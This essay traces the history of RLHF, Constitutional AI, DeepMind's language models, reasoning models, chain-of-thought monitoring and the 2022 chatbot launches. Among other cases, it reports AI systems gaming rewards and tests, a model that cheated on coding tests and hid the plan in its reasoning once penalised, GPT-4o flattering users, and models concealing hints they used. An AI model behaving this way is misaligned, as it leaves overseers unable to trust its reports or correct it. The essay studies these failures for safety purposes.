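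- In Leike's recursive reward modelling, AI assistants that people have already trained help them to judge the next, more capable one.

All three need a model that can learn from slow and expensive human judgements. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought this impractical, so they took no interest in what might go wrong if it succeeded. He first considered using a programmed judge instead of people, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing.

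### The objections to RLHF

The most common objection is that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied in January 2023 that it made little difference to revenue so far, and that other people would have developed it as it became more valuable. He also thinks it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes will turn the public against taxation. (He also made an argument about overhangs.)

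In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of three years is about three days. But they cover only his own contribution, and the effect of everyone who shared his worries could be far larger, for the same reason that Mara's and Birch's excuses fail when put together.

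Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, commented under Christiano's post that by early 2023 no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. DeepMind had also used the method on its chatbot Sparrow, but under Irving. This is quite strong evidence that RLHF arrived earlier because of the group, but weaker evidence that models that follow instructions did. In 2021, Google researchers fine-tuned a model called FLAN on many tasks with written instructions, and another large team did the same with one called T0. Neither project used RLHF or depended on fear of AI. Both models did much worse than InstructGPT on the requests of OpenAI's customers, but mostly because they had learned from academic tasks. A company with customers could easily have corrected that.

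Another worry is that RLHF hides problems, because a model that learns to avoid behaviour that looks bad may still behave badly in ways that look fine. Christiano answers that researchers can still study models without RLHF, or train a model with weak judges and have better ones check the results. He thinks the method makes realistic failures easier to produce, and the robot hand is a good example. He also doubts that companies deprived of RLHF would look for a deeper solution, because he expects them to try many cruder fixes first. That seems right about companies, but it is less reassuring to someone who fears that researchers will relax once a model seems well behaved.

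Some critics think RLHF is more dangerous than training a model to imitate people. A model trained to earn high ratings may learn to fool its raters, while an imitator is unlikely to mislead anyone except where a person would. Christiano thinks the critics are probably wrong when the models compared are equally useful, though he calls the question complicated and is unsure. He is more confident that hoping companies won't think of RLHF is no way to avoid the danger. By 2026 he counted the use of reinforcement learning to train agents among the reasons to fear a loss of control. The two positions are compatible, since today's training uses far more reinforcement learning than InstructGPT's did, but the critics' worry has become more pressing.

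The last objection is that no method based on human judgement can work for very capable AI, so RLHF was a first step in the wrong direction and gave people false hope. Christiano accepts that this would be a powerful argument if its premise were true, because most of the benefits he claims for RLHF would disappear. But he thinks the critics have shown only that the approach might fail. Most of their arguments apply to AI beyond human level, without showing how far beyond. The arguments make it plausible that a model would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions, but he thinks they can't justify 90 per cent confidence rather than 50.

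That disagreement affects how one should judge all the others. Someone who gives the approach a 50 per cent chance of helping through the most dangerous period can accept a few days of acceleration as a small drawback, but someone who gives it almost no chance will see no benefit that justifies the acceleration.

### The next step

Ngo accepts that Christiano, Irving and Leike had something beyond RLHF in mind, but writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came". He thinks the papers from 2017 to 2022 look much like what a far-sighted person with no interest in safety would have written. He notes that Christiano's theoretical case for amplification relied on imitation being safe, whereas the papers added reinforcement learning because it worked better.

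OpenAI did some research on scalable oversight, though not much. In 2021 Christiano's former team there published a system for summarising whole novels. The model summarised short passages, then summarised those summaries, and so on up to the complete book, so people could judge each step without reading the novel. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to find mistakes in ChatGPT's programming answers, and people who used it reviewed code better than people working alone. Ngo knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight and says that neither went very far.

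Christiano has conceded part of this. In the discussion under his post, he said he had expected debate and similar methods to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He found this the most compelling argument against his work, because if the later steps needed much stronger models, he could have left RLHF to others and worked in the meantime on problems that small models were good enough for.

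Marks, of Anthropic, defended starting with plain RLHF before trying debate. He argued that if debate had come first and seemed to work, researchers would have had no plain RLHF results for comparison, so they could not have told whether the arguments were helping or the model was simply benefiting from human ratings. Ngo replied that scientists should focus less on whether a method works, because that test would miss a great deal of what they could learn about debate.

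Marks is surely right about the experiments up to 2020. His argument does less to explain InstructGPT, which some of the team built to put the method into production, or why OpenAI did so little with the comparison after obtaining it. By then Christiano and Irving had left, and the people who remained had customers to serve.

Ngo also softened his view of whether anyone could have predicted the harm. A commenter told him that Yudkowsky, who is usually scathing about the laboratories' safety research, had liked the RLHF paper. Another commenter corrected this, saying that Yudkowsky had praised the 2020 paper on summaries, specifically for recognising that the method would break down under too much pressure and then measuring how much. According to this second-hand report, he called that unprecedented at the time. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable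 bet that only looks bad in hindsight. It is weak evidence for that view, since Yudkowsky was praising a measurement and not a plan to put RLHF into products.

### Anthropic's assistants and Constitutional AI

Anthropic's founders took RLHF with them. In their first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Amanda Askell and her co-authors tried to build an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. They began with a simpler method, showing a model 14 sample conversations with an ideal assistant before each request, and the model largely responded as that assistant would. They also found that larger models learned more from human comparisons than from imitating good examples. OpenAI's team then adopted the same three goals for InstructGPT.

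Askell and her co-authors argued that large language models had made it possible to study alignment directly, and that anyone able to do so needed a good excuse not to. Ngo finds this absurd, because the assistant they were aligning did not exist until they built it, and it was the forerunner of a commercial product. Both views are reasonable, since nobody can test whether an assistant will deceive its users without having an assistant, and a laboratory that builds one for that purpose can also sell it.

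In April 2022 Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with RLHF*. People chatted with its models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some wanted help with a task, while others tried to provoke harmful replies and marked which one was worse. Anthropic retrained the reward model and the assistant on new choices about once a week. Small models scored somewhat lower on standard tests after this training, as InstructGPT had, but larger ones scored slightly higher, so safety training did not have to make a model less capable. Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted, and a model trained with too much weight on harmlessness became evasive.

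Ngo points out that the paper's examples of harm include gender bias and opinions on gay marriage, and sees "harmless" as a cover for ideological control. Even if he is wrong about the motive, training a model to behave as its judges want gives considerable power to whoever chooses the judges, and the method does not specify who that should be.

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in December 2022, replaced many of the human judges with a model and a short list of written principles. In the first stage, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. Anthropic then fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model reads pairs of answers and chooses the one that fits a principle better, and those choices train the reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness, while a model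 supplied all those for harmlessness.

Constitutional AI's principles are easier for outsiders to inspect than tens of thousands of contractors' clicks. It is also the closest any laboratory had come to making scalable oversight central to its training. But it lets the AI judge alone, whereas debate and recursive reward modelling use AI to help a person judge. If the judging model has the same blind spot as the model it is training, no person is there to notice. Ngo suspects that Anthropic now uses AI so widely in its training that it can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it.

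### Human feedback in 2025 and 2026

Developers still train models on human preferences, often without reinforcement learning. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes several methods that do without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation, which a Stanford team published in 2023, an answer's reward is a constant, β, times the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to give that answer. Engineers put this reward into the formula that predicts people's preferences, which lets them train the language model directly on people's choices. Another method needs only a thumbs up or down for each answer.

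For reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, developers now rely heavily on rewards from programs that check whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests, without human judgement. DeepSeek trained R1 largely in this way in 2025, then used reward models based on human preferences in a final stage to make it helpful and harmless in general conversation. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, and says that Claude uses it to write training examples and rank possible answers. The leading laboratories don't disclose how much of their training depends on human judgements. What they and DeepSeek have published suggests that human judgements now matter mainly for a model's manner, its refusals and tasks with no clear right answer, and that AI models make a growing share of the judgements even in these areas.

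Over-optimisation also remains a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it made the model flatter users and praise bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

Scalable oversight has become commercially valuable. Automatic checks cannot grade a legal strategy or a report on why another AI misbehaved, so companies that want to train models on such work need better ways to judge it. Ngo expects this to be the next big obstacle to more capable AI, and fears that the laboratories will develop oversight good enough to train their current models but not to supervise much stronger ones. Marks wants to solve the same problem because he hopes that AI will help with safety research, much of which is equally hard to grade.

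## DeepMind's turn to language models and whether they are a safer route

DeepMind spent most of its first decade training agents, programs that act in an environment and learn from rewards. In 2013 its researchers taught a neural network to play Atari games using only the screen pixels and the score. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human players and then improved by playing against itself. A year later AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee. People at DeepMind could reasonably conclude that a strong enough learner did not need human knowledge.

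By 2022 DeepMind had also built some of the world's best language models, which learned almost everything from human writing. Irving, who had come from OpenAI, did much to bring this about. Some people at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer path to general intelligence than agents trained by reward. If they were right, the turn to language models could improve safety much more than any single safety technique, provided the advantage lasts.

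### Agents in simulated worlds

Hassabis doubted that a machine could become intelligent by reading. DeepMind's business plan had listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among mistaken but influential hypotheses, according to an extract from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* in UX Magazine. Hassabis told Mallaby that he used to ask himself how much you would know if you had read all of Wikipedia. He thought you would know quite a lot, but probably not that a dropped glass will smash, or what it feels like to pick up a glass. Researchers call this the grounding problem. A database can state that a dog has legs without giving a machine any way to tell which pixels in a photograph are the legs. Hassabis wanted machines to get their grounding from experience, in a robot's body or a game-like simulation.

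He also thought human life was too varied for any collection of text to cover. He would once have guessed that describing it took something like 10^50 bits of information. He now thinks the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet capture most of what people do.

Ngo, who worked at DeepMind, remembers Legg's secretive AGI team training AIs to control virtual bodies. For a while, the team was building a huge game world called Gaia, in which agents were supposed to repeat parts of evolution, including hunting and eating each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. In *What just happened?*, he recalls that the only people at DeepMind working on language around 2018 and 2019 were also using game-like worlds, where they taught avatars to follow instructions. He did some of this work with Leike and another colleague.

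That recollection is probably too narrow. DeepMind had employed language specialists for years, and in November 2019 Jack Rae and three colleagues published a language model with a better memory for long texts and a test built from thousands of old books. The company had the expertise to build a very large language model but little interest in doing so. In 2019 Leike gave the safety team a talk arguing, partly from the success of scaling, that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo's impression is that Legg was almost the only other person at DeepMind who was sympathetic.

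### Irving and Gopher

Irving arrived that year knowing that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. By Mallaby's account, he could not tell his new colleagues this outright, but he warned them that they needed to do better. He also wrote out for them the argument of "Language Is Enough", a paper from his time at OpenAI. According to the paper, people put much of their experience of the world into what they write, so a model that learns from their writing gets some grounding second-hand.

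Hassabis now concedes most of this. He told Mallaby that grounding was the first thing he misjudged, and that language models get grounding from the people hired to test them. Testers can't be the main explanation, because GPT-3 could already answer a wide range of questions before anyone had rated its answers. Irving's explanation fits the evidence better.

DeepMind continued its old programme. In 2021 David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and three colleagues published *Reward Is Enough*, which argued that an agent seeking reward in a rich enough environment could develop every ability we associate with intelligence, including language. That July another team announced agents that had played about 700,000 different games across 4,000 simulated worlds.

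By then, DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Irving and Rae had started the project in 2020, and training took about five weeks that November and December. DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, then announced it in *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), alongside a paper on the ethical and social risks of such models and another on training them more efficiently.

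Gopher beat the previous best result on 100 of 124 tasks, as InfoQ (2022) reported. On a large exam covering 57 subjects, from law to medicine, it scored 60 per cent, while GPT-3 had scored 44. The team had also trained smaller versions, starting at 44 million parameters, so they could see what size was good for. It helped a great deal with reading comprehension and fact-checking but much less with logic and mathematics. (Reinforcement learning later did much more for those.)

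Irving was a safety researcher, and the Gopher paper described language models as a powerful tool for developing safe AI and called this a central motivation. But if Mallaby is right, the message that a rival was ahead persuaded DeepMind. Irving might have been acting for safety reasons while everyone else was responding to competition.

Irving probably brought DeepMind's first very large language model forward by between a few months and two years. There is too little evidence for a more precise estimate. DeepMind would probably not have ignored GPT-3 for long without him, because it had Rae and Google's chips, and OpenAI had published the GPT-3 results in May 2020.

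### From Gopher to Sparrow

Irving went back to working on oversight while others took over the scaling. In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan (2022) interviewed him about three projects meant as steps toward debate between AIs. In one, a language model wrote test questions for a chatbot based on Gopher and uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies, far more than people could have found by hand. In another, researchers trained a model to estimate how unsure it should be about an answer's quality.

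The third, GopherCite, backed up its answers with quotations from web pages. Human judges found its answers good and well supported 80 per cent of the time on one set of factual questions, and 67 per cent on a harder set that called for explanations. When it declined the third of questions for which its confidence was lowest, those figures rose to 90 and 80 per cent. The quotations make oversight easier, since checking one is quicker than researching the question, and they are also an obvious product feature.

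DeepMind applied these ideas in Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022. Sparrow was built on Chinchilla, the smaller model that had outperformed Gopher, and could search Google for evidence. The researchers trained it with RLHF, asking people which of several replies they preferred. Hoping to make human judgements more precise, they also wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to be human, and asked people to try to make Sparrow break a particular rule. They trained a separate model to predict violations.

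People who tried to trick Sparrow got it to break a rule 8 per cent of the time, about a third as often as the model it started from. When Sparrow answered a factual question and cited evidence, judges found the answer plausible and supported 78 per cent of the time. DeepMind did not release it, but Ngo considers the work important for Gemini. Hassabis has said that he expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. He later concluded that it was necessary for building a real chatbot.

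Irving has since described his own doubts in a post about joining the British government's AI institute. He wrote that technical safety work inside laboratories makes AI safer and also speeds up its development. He thought the arguments that the benefits outweigh the harm were often correct, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day". The post is some evidence that he took the harm seriously, but it doesn't show how large the harm was.

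### The case for language models

Some people thought this route was safer partly because of what can happen when an agent learns without human text. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where its boat could circle for ever, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

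The agent had no way of knowing what a race was, but a language model can learn about races and cheating from the great deal people have written about both. It may still cheat, but its trainers can describe what they want and expect it to understand. An agent trained in something like Gaia might have become just as capable while using concepts of its own that nobody could understand.

Language models were also attractive because, on their own, they do not seem to pursue any particular goal. Two of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 stressed that only systems with enough agency are worrying, and that a bare language model lacks the long-term goals that most catastrophe scenarios require. This advantage was always fragile, because companies had a strong incentive to turn the models into agents.

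Christiano made a more careful version of the argument in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He compared two ways to build an AI that can carry out a long project. One is to train an enormous network end to end on whether the project succeeds. The other is to have a weaker language model plan, write down its intermediate results and pass them to other copies, with each step in a form that people can read. Christiano thought the second kind of system was unusually safe, because most of his fear of an AI takeover came from optimising a system that nobody can see into. He argued that, for a given level of capability, the world is safer if more of that capability comes from the visible steps and less from the size of the model.

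That is an argument for building agents from small language models. It gives little support to building Gopher, which was one of the largest language models trained up to that time. It also doesn't support training the finished agent on its results, which is how developers now produce their best agents.

In his reply to Ngo, Marks said language models are part of the reason current AIs do so little damage. He mentioned a popular explanation called persona selection, which holds that a model learns to play a vast range of characters, honest and dishonest, by learning to predict text. Further training then mostly selects one of them, the helpful assistant, which comes with a good deal of ordinary human decency that nobody had to specify.

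An experiment from early 2025 supports that explanation. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then gave malicious or alarming answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. This hardly happened when the researchers kept the same code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, because providing it no longer implied a bad character. So a model does seem to generalise from what sort of person would act this way, and a fairly small amount of training can give it a bad character.

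Ngo has another worry about characters. If every copy of Claude has the same strong personality, he expects the copies to cooperate with each other more reliably than other models would. A failure in one copy would then be likely to occur in all of them, and would be harder to detect. Nobody has shown that this is happening, but the risk would have been smaller under the older picture of many different agents trained in many different ways.

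### The missing ingredient

While at DeepMind, Ngo heard the argument that language models were safer, and he now thinks it mostly served people who wanted to build them anyway. He writes that, in hindsight, language models were a crucial bottleneck on AI capabilities, so anyone who sped up their development was speeding up AI about as directly as possible.

DeepMind's later work supports his view of the bottleneck. SIMA, an agent it built in 2024 to follow instructions in video games, completed less than half as many tasks as people did. In November 2025 DeepMind built a new version around Gemini and reported that the success rate had roughly doubled. A decade of training in simulated worlds had produced excellent specialist agents, but a general agent seems to have needed a model trained on internet text.

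This doesn't refute the claim that language models are safer, because the claim compares systems of equal ability. Someone can believe both that language models brought powerful AI forward by years and that the result is less dangerous than what would have come later. Whether that was better overall depends on how much safer it is and on what people would have done with the extra years. The people who made the argument at DeepMind seem not to have considered how those years could have been used. They treated acceleration as a benefit because it favoured the better paradigm, when it was a drawback.

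Ngo's accusation of insincerity goes further. He says that anyone afraid of reinforcement learning should be very reluctant to pioneer RLHF, yet researchers at all three laboratories scaled up language models and then added it. I think this proves less than he claims, because the danger people saw in reinforcement learning depended on where the reward came from and how strongly training optimized for it.

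Sparrow's reward came from human judgements, and a penalty kept the model close to where it had started. Someone worried about agents exploiting a badly chosen reward, like the boat in a racing game that circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race, could sincerely prefer this approach. But anyone who held this view should have asked how much reinforcement learning would be too much, and the papers on Gopher and Sparrow set no limit.

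### Reasoning models

Since 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers have used much more reinforcement learning to train language models. OpenAI kept its method secret, so DeepSeek's account of R1 is better evidence of what reinforcement learning on this scale does to a language model.

DeepSeek started with an experiment called R1-Zero. The company took a model trained to predict text and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and in the requested format, and DeepSeek didn't show the model how to reason. The model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It learned to write longer chains of thought and to go back and check its steps.

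R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed languages. It still used recognisable words, so the training had not turned a language model into something wholly alien, but the training reward did not encourage readability. To make R1's reasoning easier to read, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered the model's performance.

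Readable reasoning can also mislead. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer added. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and R1's in 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader would have thought that the model had worked out the answer itself.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works better when the task is hard. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it can't do a long calculation that way, so it has to write out the important steps. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2025 that when models needed their chain of thought to solve a problem, they struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. Catastrophic plans would presumably be hard tasks, which is the best reason to think that monitoring could work where it matters most, though this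 reason gets weaker as models learn to do more without writing.

### Why researchers asked developers not to grade the reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI published the experiment that did most to shape the norm. Its researchers were training a reasoning model on programming tasks, and the model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its chain of thought often included a plan to cheat. A second model given this reasoning caught 95 per cent of the cheating, while one given only the actions and the result caught 60 per cent.

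The researchers then penalized the model during training for thinking about cheating. It cheated slightly less, but much of the remaining cheating no longer showed in its reasoning, so training against the monitor had made the monitor less effective. The researchers recommended that developers avoid strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought, even if avoiding it has some drawbacks.

In July about 40 researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the AI Security Institute and several independent groups published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Legg and Irving were among them, and Sutskever and Schulman endorsed the paper. The researchers warned that developers could destroy this opportunity by using more reinforcement learning, which rewards results however the model reaches them, or by grading the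 reasoning directly. Training a model to write pleasing answers could also indirectly change its reasoning to match, and new designs could let a model think in numbers and never write its thoughts down. The researchers asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train the model and whether to release it. They did not ask for a ban on any of these training methods or designs.

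Developers say they mostly comply. When OpenAI released o1, it said it could not train the model's reasoning to follow its policies or please users, because it wanted to read the model's thoughts unaltered. This was one reason it hid the raw reasoning from customers, since a company that shows its model's reasoning will soon want to make it polite. But hiding the reasoning also prevents outsiders from monitoring it themselves. OpenAI also said it had not directly supervised the reasoning of the open models it published in 2025, and Anthropic said it had left the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of its usual character training.

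DeepSeek did not follow the norm with R1, which came out before the joint paper. It rewarded the model for reasoning in a single language and checked the reasoning for harmful content. Labs can also break the norm by accident. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let its grading code see the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview in about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes. Outsiders could not have found this out themselves.

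In December 2025 OpenAI published a set of tests for monitorability and found no clear sign that reinforcement learning, in the amounts then common, was reducing it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing that month. This happened even though OpenAI had helped to write the joint paper that warned of such a decline and had its own tests for the problem. The result covers only one model, and it doesn't show that monitoring has become useless.

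### Chosen, lucky or being lost

Safety-motivated people chose language models partly for safety. Amodei and Irving wanted systems that could discuss human values, and Irving's work on debate depended on AIs that argue in words. They were right that language would make human oversight easier. Hassabis, who had much more power at DeepMind, had favored a different approach.

Language models' chain of thought, the advantage that safety researchers now value most, came largely by luck. Researchers at Google made chain-of-thought prompting famous in January 2022 because it improved models' answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions. Some people worried about safety had tried to keep the technique quiet because they saw it as a dangerous way to get more out of models. Ngo understands that a researcher known as Janus knew of it more than a year before it became mainstream and did not publicise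 it, for fear of speeding up AI. In the comments under *What just happened?*, a former participant in EleutherAI recalls pushing hard for the group to do the same, and is no longer sure that was right. Three years after the technique became famous, many of the field's leading researchers were asking companies to protect chain of thought.

Ngo wants people to ask which properties will survive in much more capable systems, rather than call a whole paradigm "safe". By that standard the record is mixed. Today's models are still trained first on human text and mostly behave like a recognisable character. Their reasoning is still often readable, but less reliably in at least one of the strongest models.

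Models will face more pressure to reason in something other than human language. Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted in *Big Picture AI Safety* that truly general models might have to reason in something more abstract than language. In 2025 Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should learn mainly from their own experience, and that more efficient ways of thinking than human language surely exist. Their proposal returns to DeepMind's original programme, but starts from a language model. AlphaGo also started from human examples, and its successor dropped them within two years.

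Language models are therefore losing some of the features that make them safer, and will probably lose more unless developers sacrifice performance to preserve them. DeepSeek gave up a little performance to make R1's reasoning readable. A laboratory in a close race may have to make a much larger sacrifice next time, and its competitors will have no easy way to check whether it did.

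## ChatGPT, Claude and the chatbot releases of 2022

By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a chatbot good enough to show the public, and people worried about AI safety had helped build both. Anthropic kept its chatbot, Claude, private and says it did so to avoid starting a race between AI developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT free on the web on 30 November, and such a race followed.

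### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

ChatGPT descended from two earlier OpenAI projects, InstructGPT and WebGPT. InstructGPT used human feedback to make GPT-3 follow requests. WebGPT, which OpenAI described in December 2021, was a version of GPT-3 that could look things up.

WebGPT received web pages as plain text and issued commands, such as searching Bing, following a link or saving a passage as a quotation. It then wrote an answer that cited the saved passages. The team first trained it to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same text-only browser. The team also trained a reward model on about 21,500 comparisons people made between pairs of answers.

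The team tried two ways of using that reward model, and both showed that human comparisons could improve on imitation alone. Reinforcement learning produced answers that people preferred to the plain imitator's 58 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 68 per cent when the imitator wrote 64 answers and the team kept the one with the highest reward, but this took far more computation for each question.

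Schulman worked on WebGPT, and in *What just happened?* Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model able to look up facts would be more honest. This attracted several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. The argument was reasonable, and WebGPT's quotations did make its answers easier to check, but a search engine that answers questions in full sentences is also an obvious product.

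A researcher who was around the team at the time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". It kept WebGPT's question-and-answer format, human feedback and much of its code, but dropped the browsing, which was unreliable. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. Contractors wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. OpenAI mixed these with InstructGPT's data for supervised fine-tuning, then trained the model further with RLHF.

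In the 2024 podcast interview *John Schulman*, Patel introduces Schulman as the person who led ChatGPT's creation. Habryka thinks Schulman cared enough about safety that he would have dropped RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubts this, because he thinks Schulman wanted to make useful things. Schulman's later career is compatible with either view. He moved to Anthropic in August 2024, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and left about six months later.

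### Why OpenAI launched it

OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and said it wanted users' feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. It also presented the launch as part of "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing gradually stronger systems and learning from their use. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that Altman wanted both to see how people used it and to beat competitors, and that he pushed for the launch although some staff doubted it was ready. According to Hao, the competitor was Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders had heard a rumour that their former colleagues there were working on a chatbot.

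OpenAI saw the launch of ChatGPT as a small step. It had finished training GPT-4 in August and was still testing it, while ChatGPT ran on a weaker model. OpenAI was already selling closely related models to programmers. Over drinks the night before the launch, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to press reporting quoted in *Cage match in valley 2 Google suits up* (2023). More than a million people used ChatGPT in its first five days, and engineers had to take computing power from other projects to keep it running.

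OpenAI considered ChatGPT a minor release and did not foresee the reaction to it. This makes it hard to accuse the company of deliberately starting a frenzy. It also damages the case for iterative deployment, which depends on a laboratory having some idea of how the world will react to each release.

Ngo, who was at OpenAI at the time, doesn't remember how, or whether, the team justified the launch of ChatGPT on safety grounds. He expects that people argued another company would release a chatbot if OpenAI didn't. The most likely company to do so was Anthropic, which was holding back its own chatbot because of safety concerns.

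### Anthropic's decision to wait

Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 Time profile, that Anthropic had roughly 50 employees when it finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, and that they were in awe of the model. Amodei decided to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it, and ChatGPT appeared about three months later. He told Perrigo that he suspected he had made the right decision, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

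He sounded surer in a February 2026 podcast interview reported by NDTV, where he said Anthropic had worried that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Once another company had gone first, Anthropic felt free to follow. He thought the world had probably "gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI as a result.

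Both interviews took place after ChatGPT's success had made the decision look noble, so earlier evidence is more useful. It leaves little doubt that Anthropic had a model it could have released. *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, also after ChatGPT, dates the first version of Claude to the spring of 2022 and says the company chose to use it for safety research. Anthropic's paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant came out before ChatGPT, in April 2022, and describes people holding long conversations with a model trained with RLHF. By January 2023, outsiders with private access were publishing comparisons between Claude and ChatGPT.

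Anthropic's motive for waiting is less certain. One person who discussed the policy with Amodei in late October 2022 later recalled it as building models at the frontier, offering access only to second-best ones, and waiting for someone else to raise the standard. That recollection fits Amodei's account. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, but the person wrote about it afterwards. As a small company, Anthropic also had ordinary reasons to wait. OpenAI could barely keep ChatGPT running even with Microsoft's computers, and Amodei has told Fortune that when Anthropic started, its founders had no idea how it would make money. Perrigo's estimate that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars assumes that the company could have served the customers.

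In October 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, used Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as a case study in a report on how governments and companies can make their intentions believable. The report examined costly signals, which are promises or actions that hurt the sender if they prove false or go wrong. It treated the delay as a credible sign of restraint and classed it as an instalment cost, one incurred over time, because Anthropic was giving up future revenue. Helen Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board, which made the comparison with ChatGPT awkward. The delay showed that Anthropic was willing to give up revenue, but the company may have had reasons besides fear of a race, since a reputation for caution helped it to recruit.

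### What followed

According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023), ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users by January 2023 and may have been the fastest-growing internet service ever. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI and began putting OpenAI's models into Office and Bing. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* describes a rush of investors to OpenAI and a reported valuation of $29 billion.

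Google declared a "code red", according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, and released its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. In April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, and the combined laboratory built Gemini. China's large technology companies also rushed to release chatbots. In *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute called the competition "a race to the bottom" and worried that companies were selling products before anyone understood how they would behave or what people would do with them.

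Some of this was under way before ChatGPT's release. The Wall Street Journal had reported in October 2022 that Microsoft and OpenAI were in advanced talks about a new investment, so ChatGPT can't have caused the whole $10 billion investment, though it may have improved the terms. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had demonstrated in 2021 but kept out of general use. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA had left to found Character.AI, which opened a public chatbot in September 2022. The main change after ChatGPT was that large companies became more willing to risk their reputations.

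The attention had some benefits for safety. Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to dangers that Amodei had worried about for years. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka feared the opposite, expecting regulation to be much harder once Microsoft and Google had both committed to AI. Another commenter replied that giant companies often like regulation, since they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. Any rules that result may not be the ones that someone worried about extinction would want.

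### Christiano and Habryka on the size of the effect

Christiano published his defence of RLHF in January 2023 and called the method unimportant to the industry's revenue so far. This baffled Habryka, to whom RLHF seemed almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that RLHF accounted for most of that effect. Christiano called the figure "totally unreasonable".

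Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than this suggests. When Christiano asked how much would be invested in AI in 2023, Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, counting internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 per cent of that, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree to a rise of that size.

Habryka had also tried to show that $10 billion was plausible. He assumed that about half of each year's investment could vary with circumstances, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Product success therefore accounted for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT had to be responsible for between 8 and 20 per cent of that for the $10 billion figure to hold. Because every input is a guess, the calculation shows only that the figure isn't absurd.

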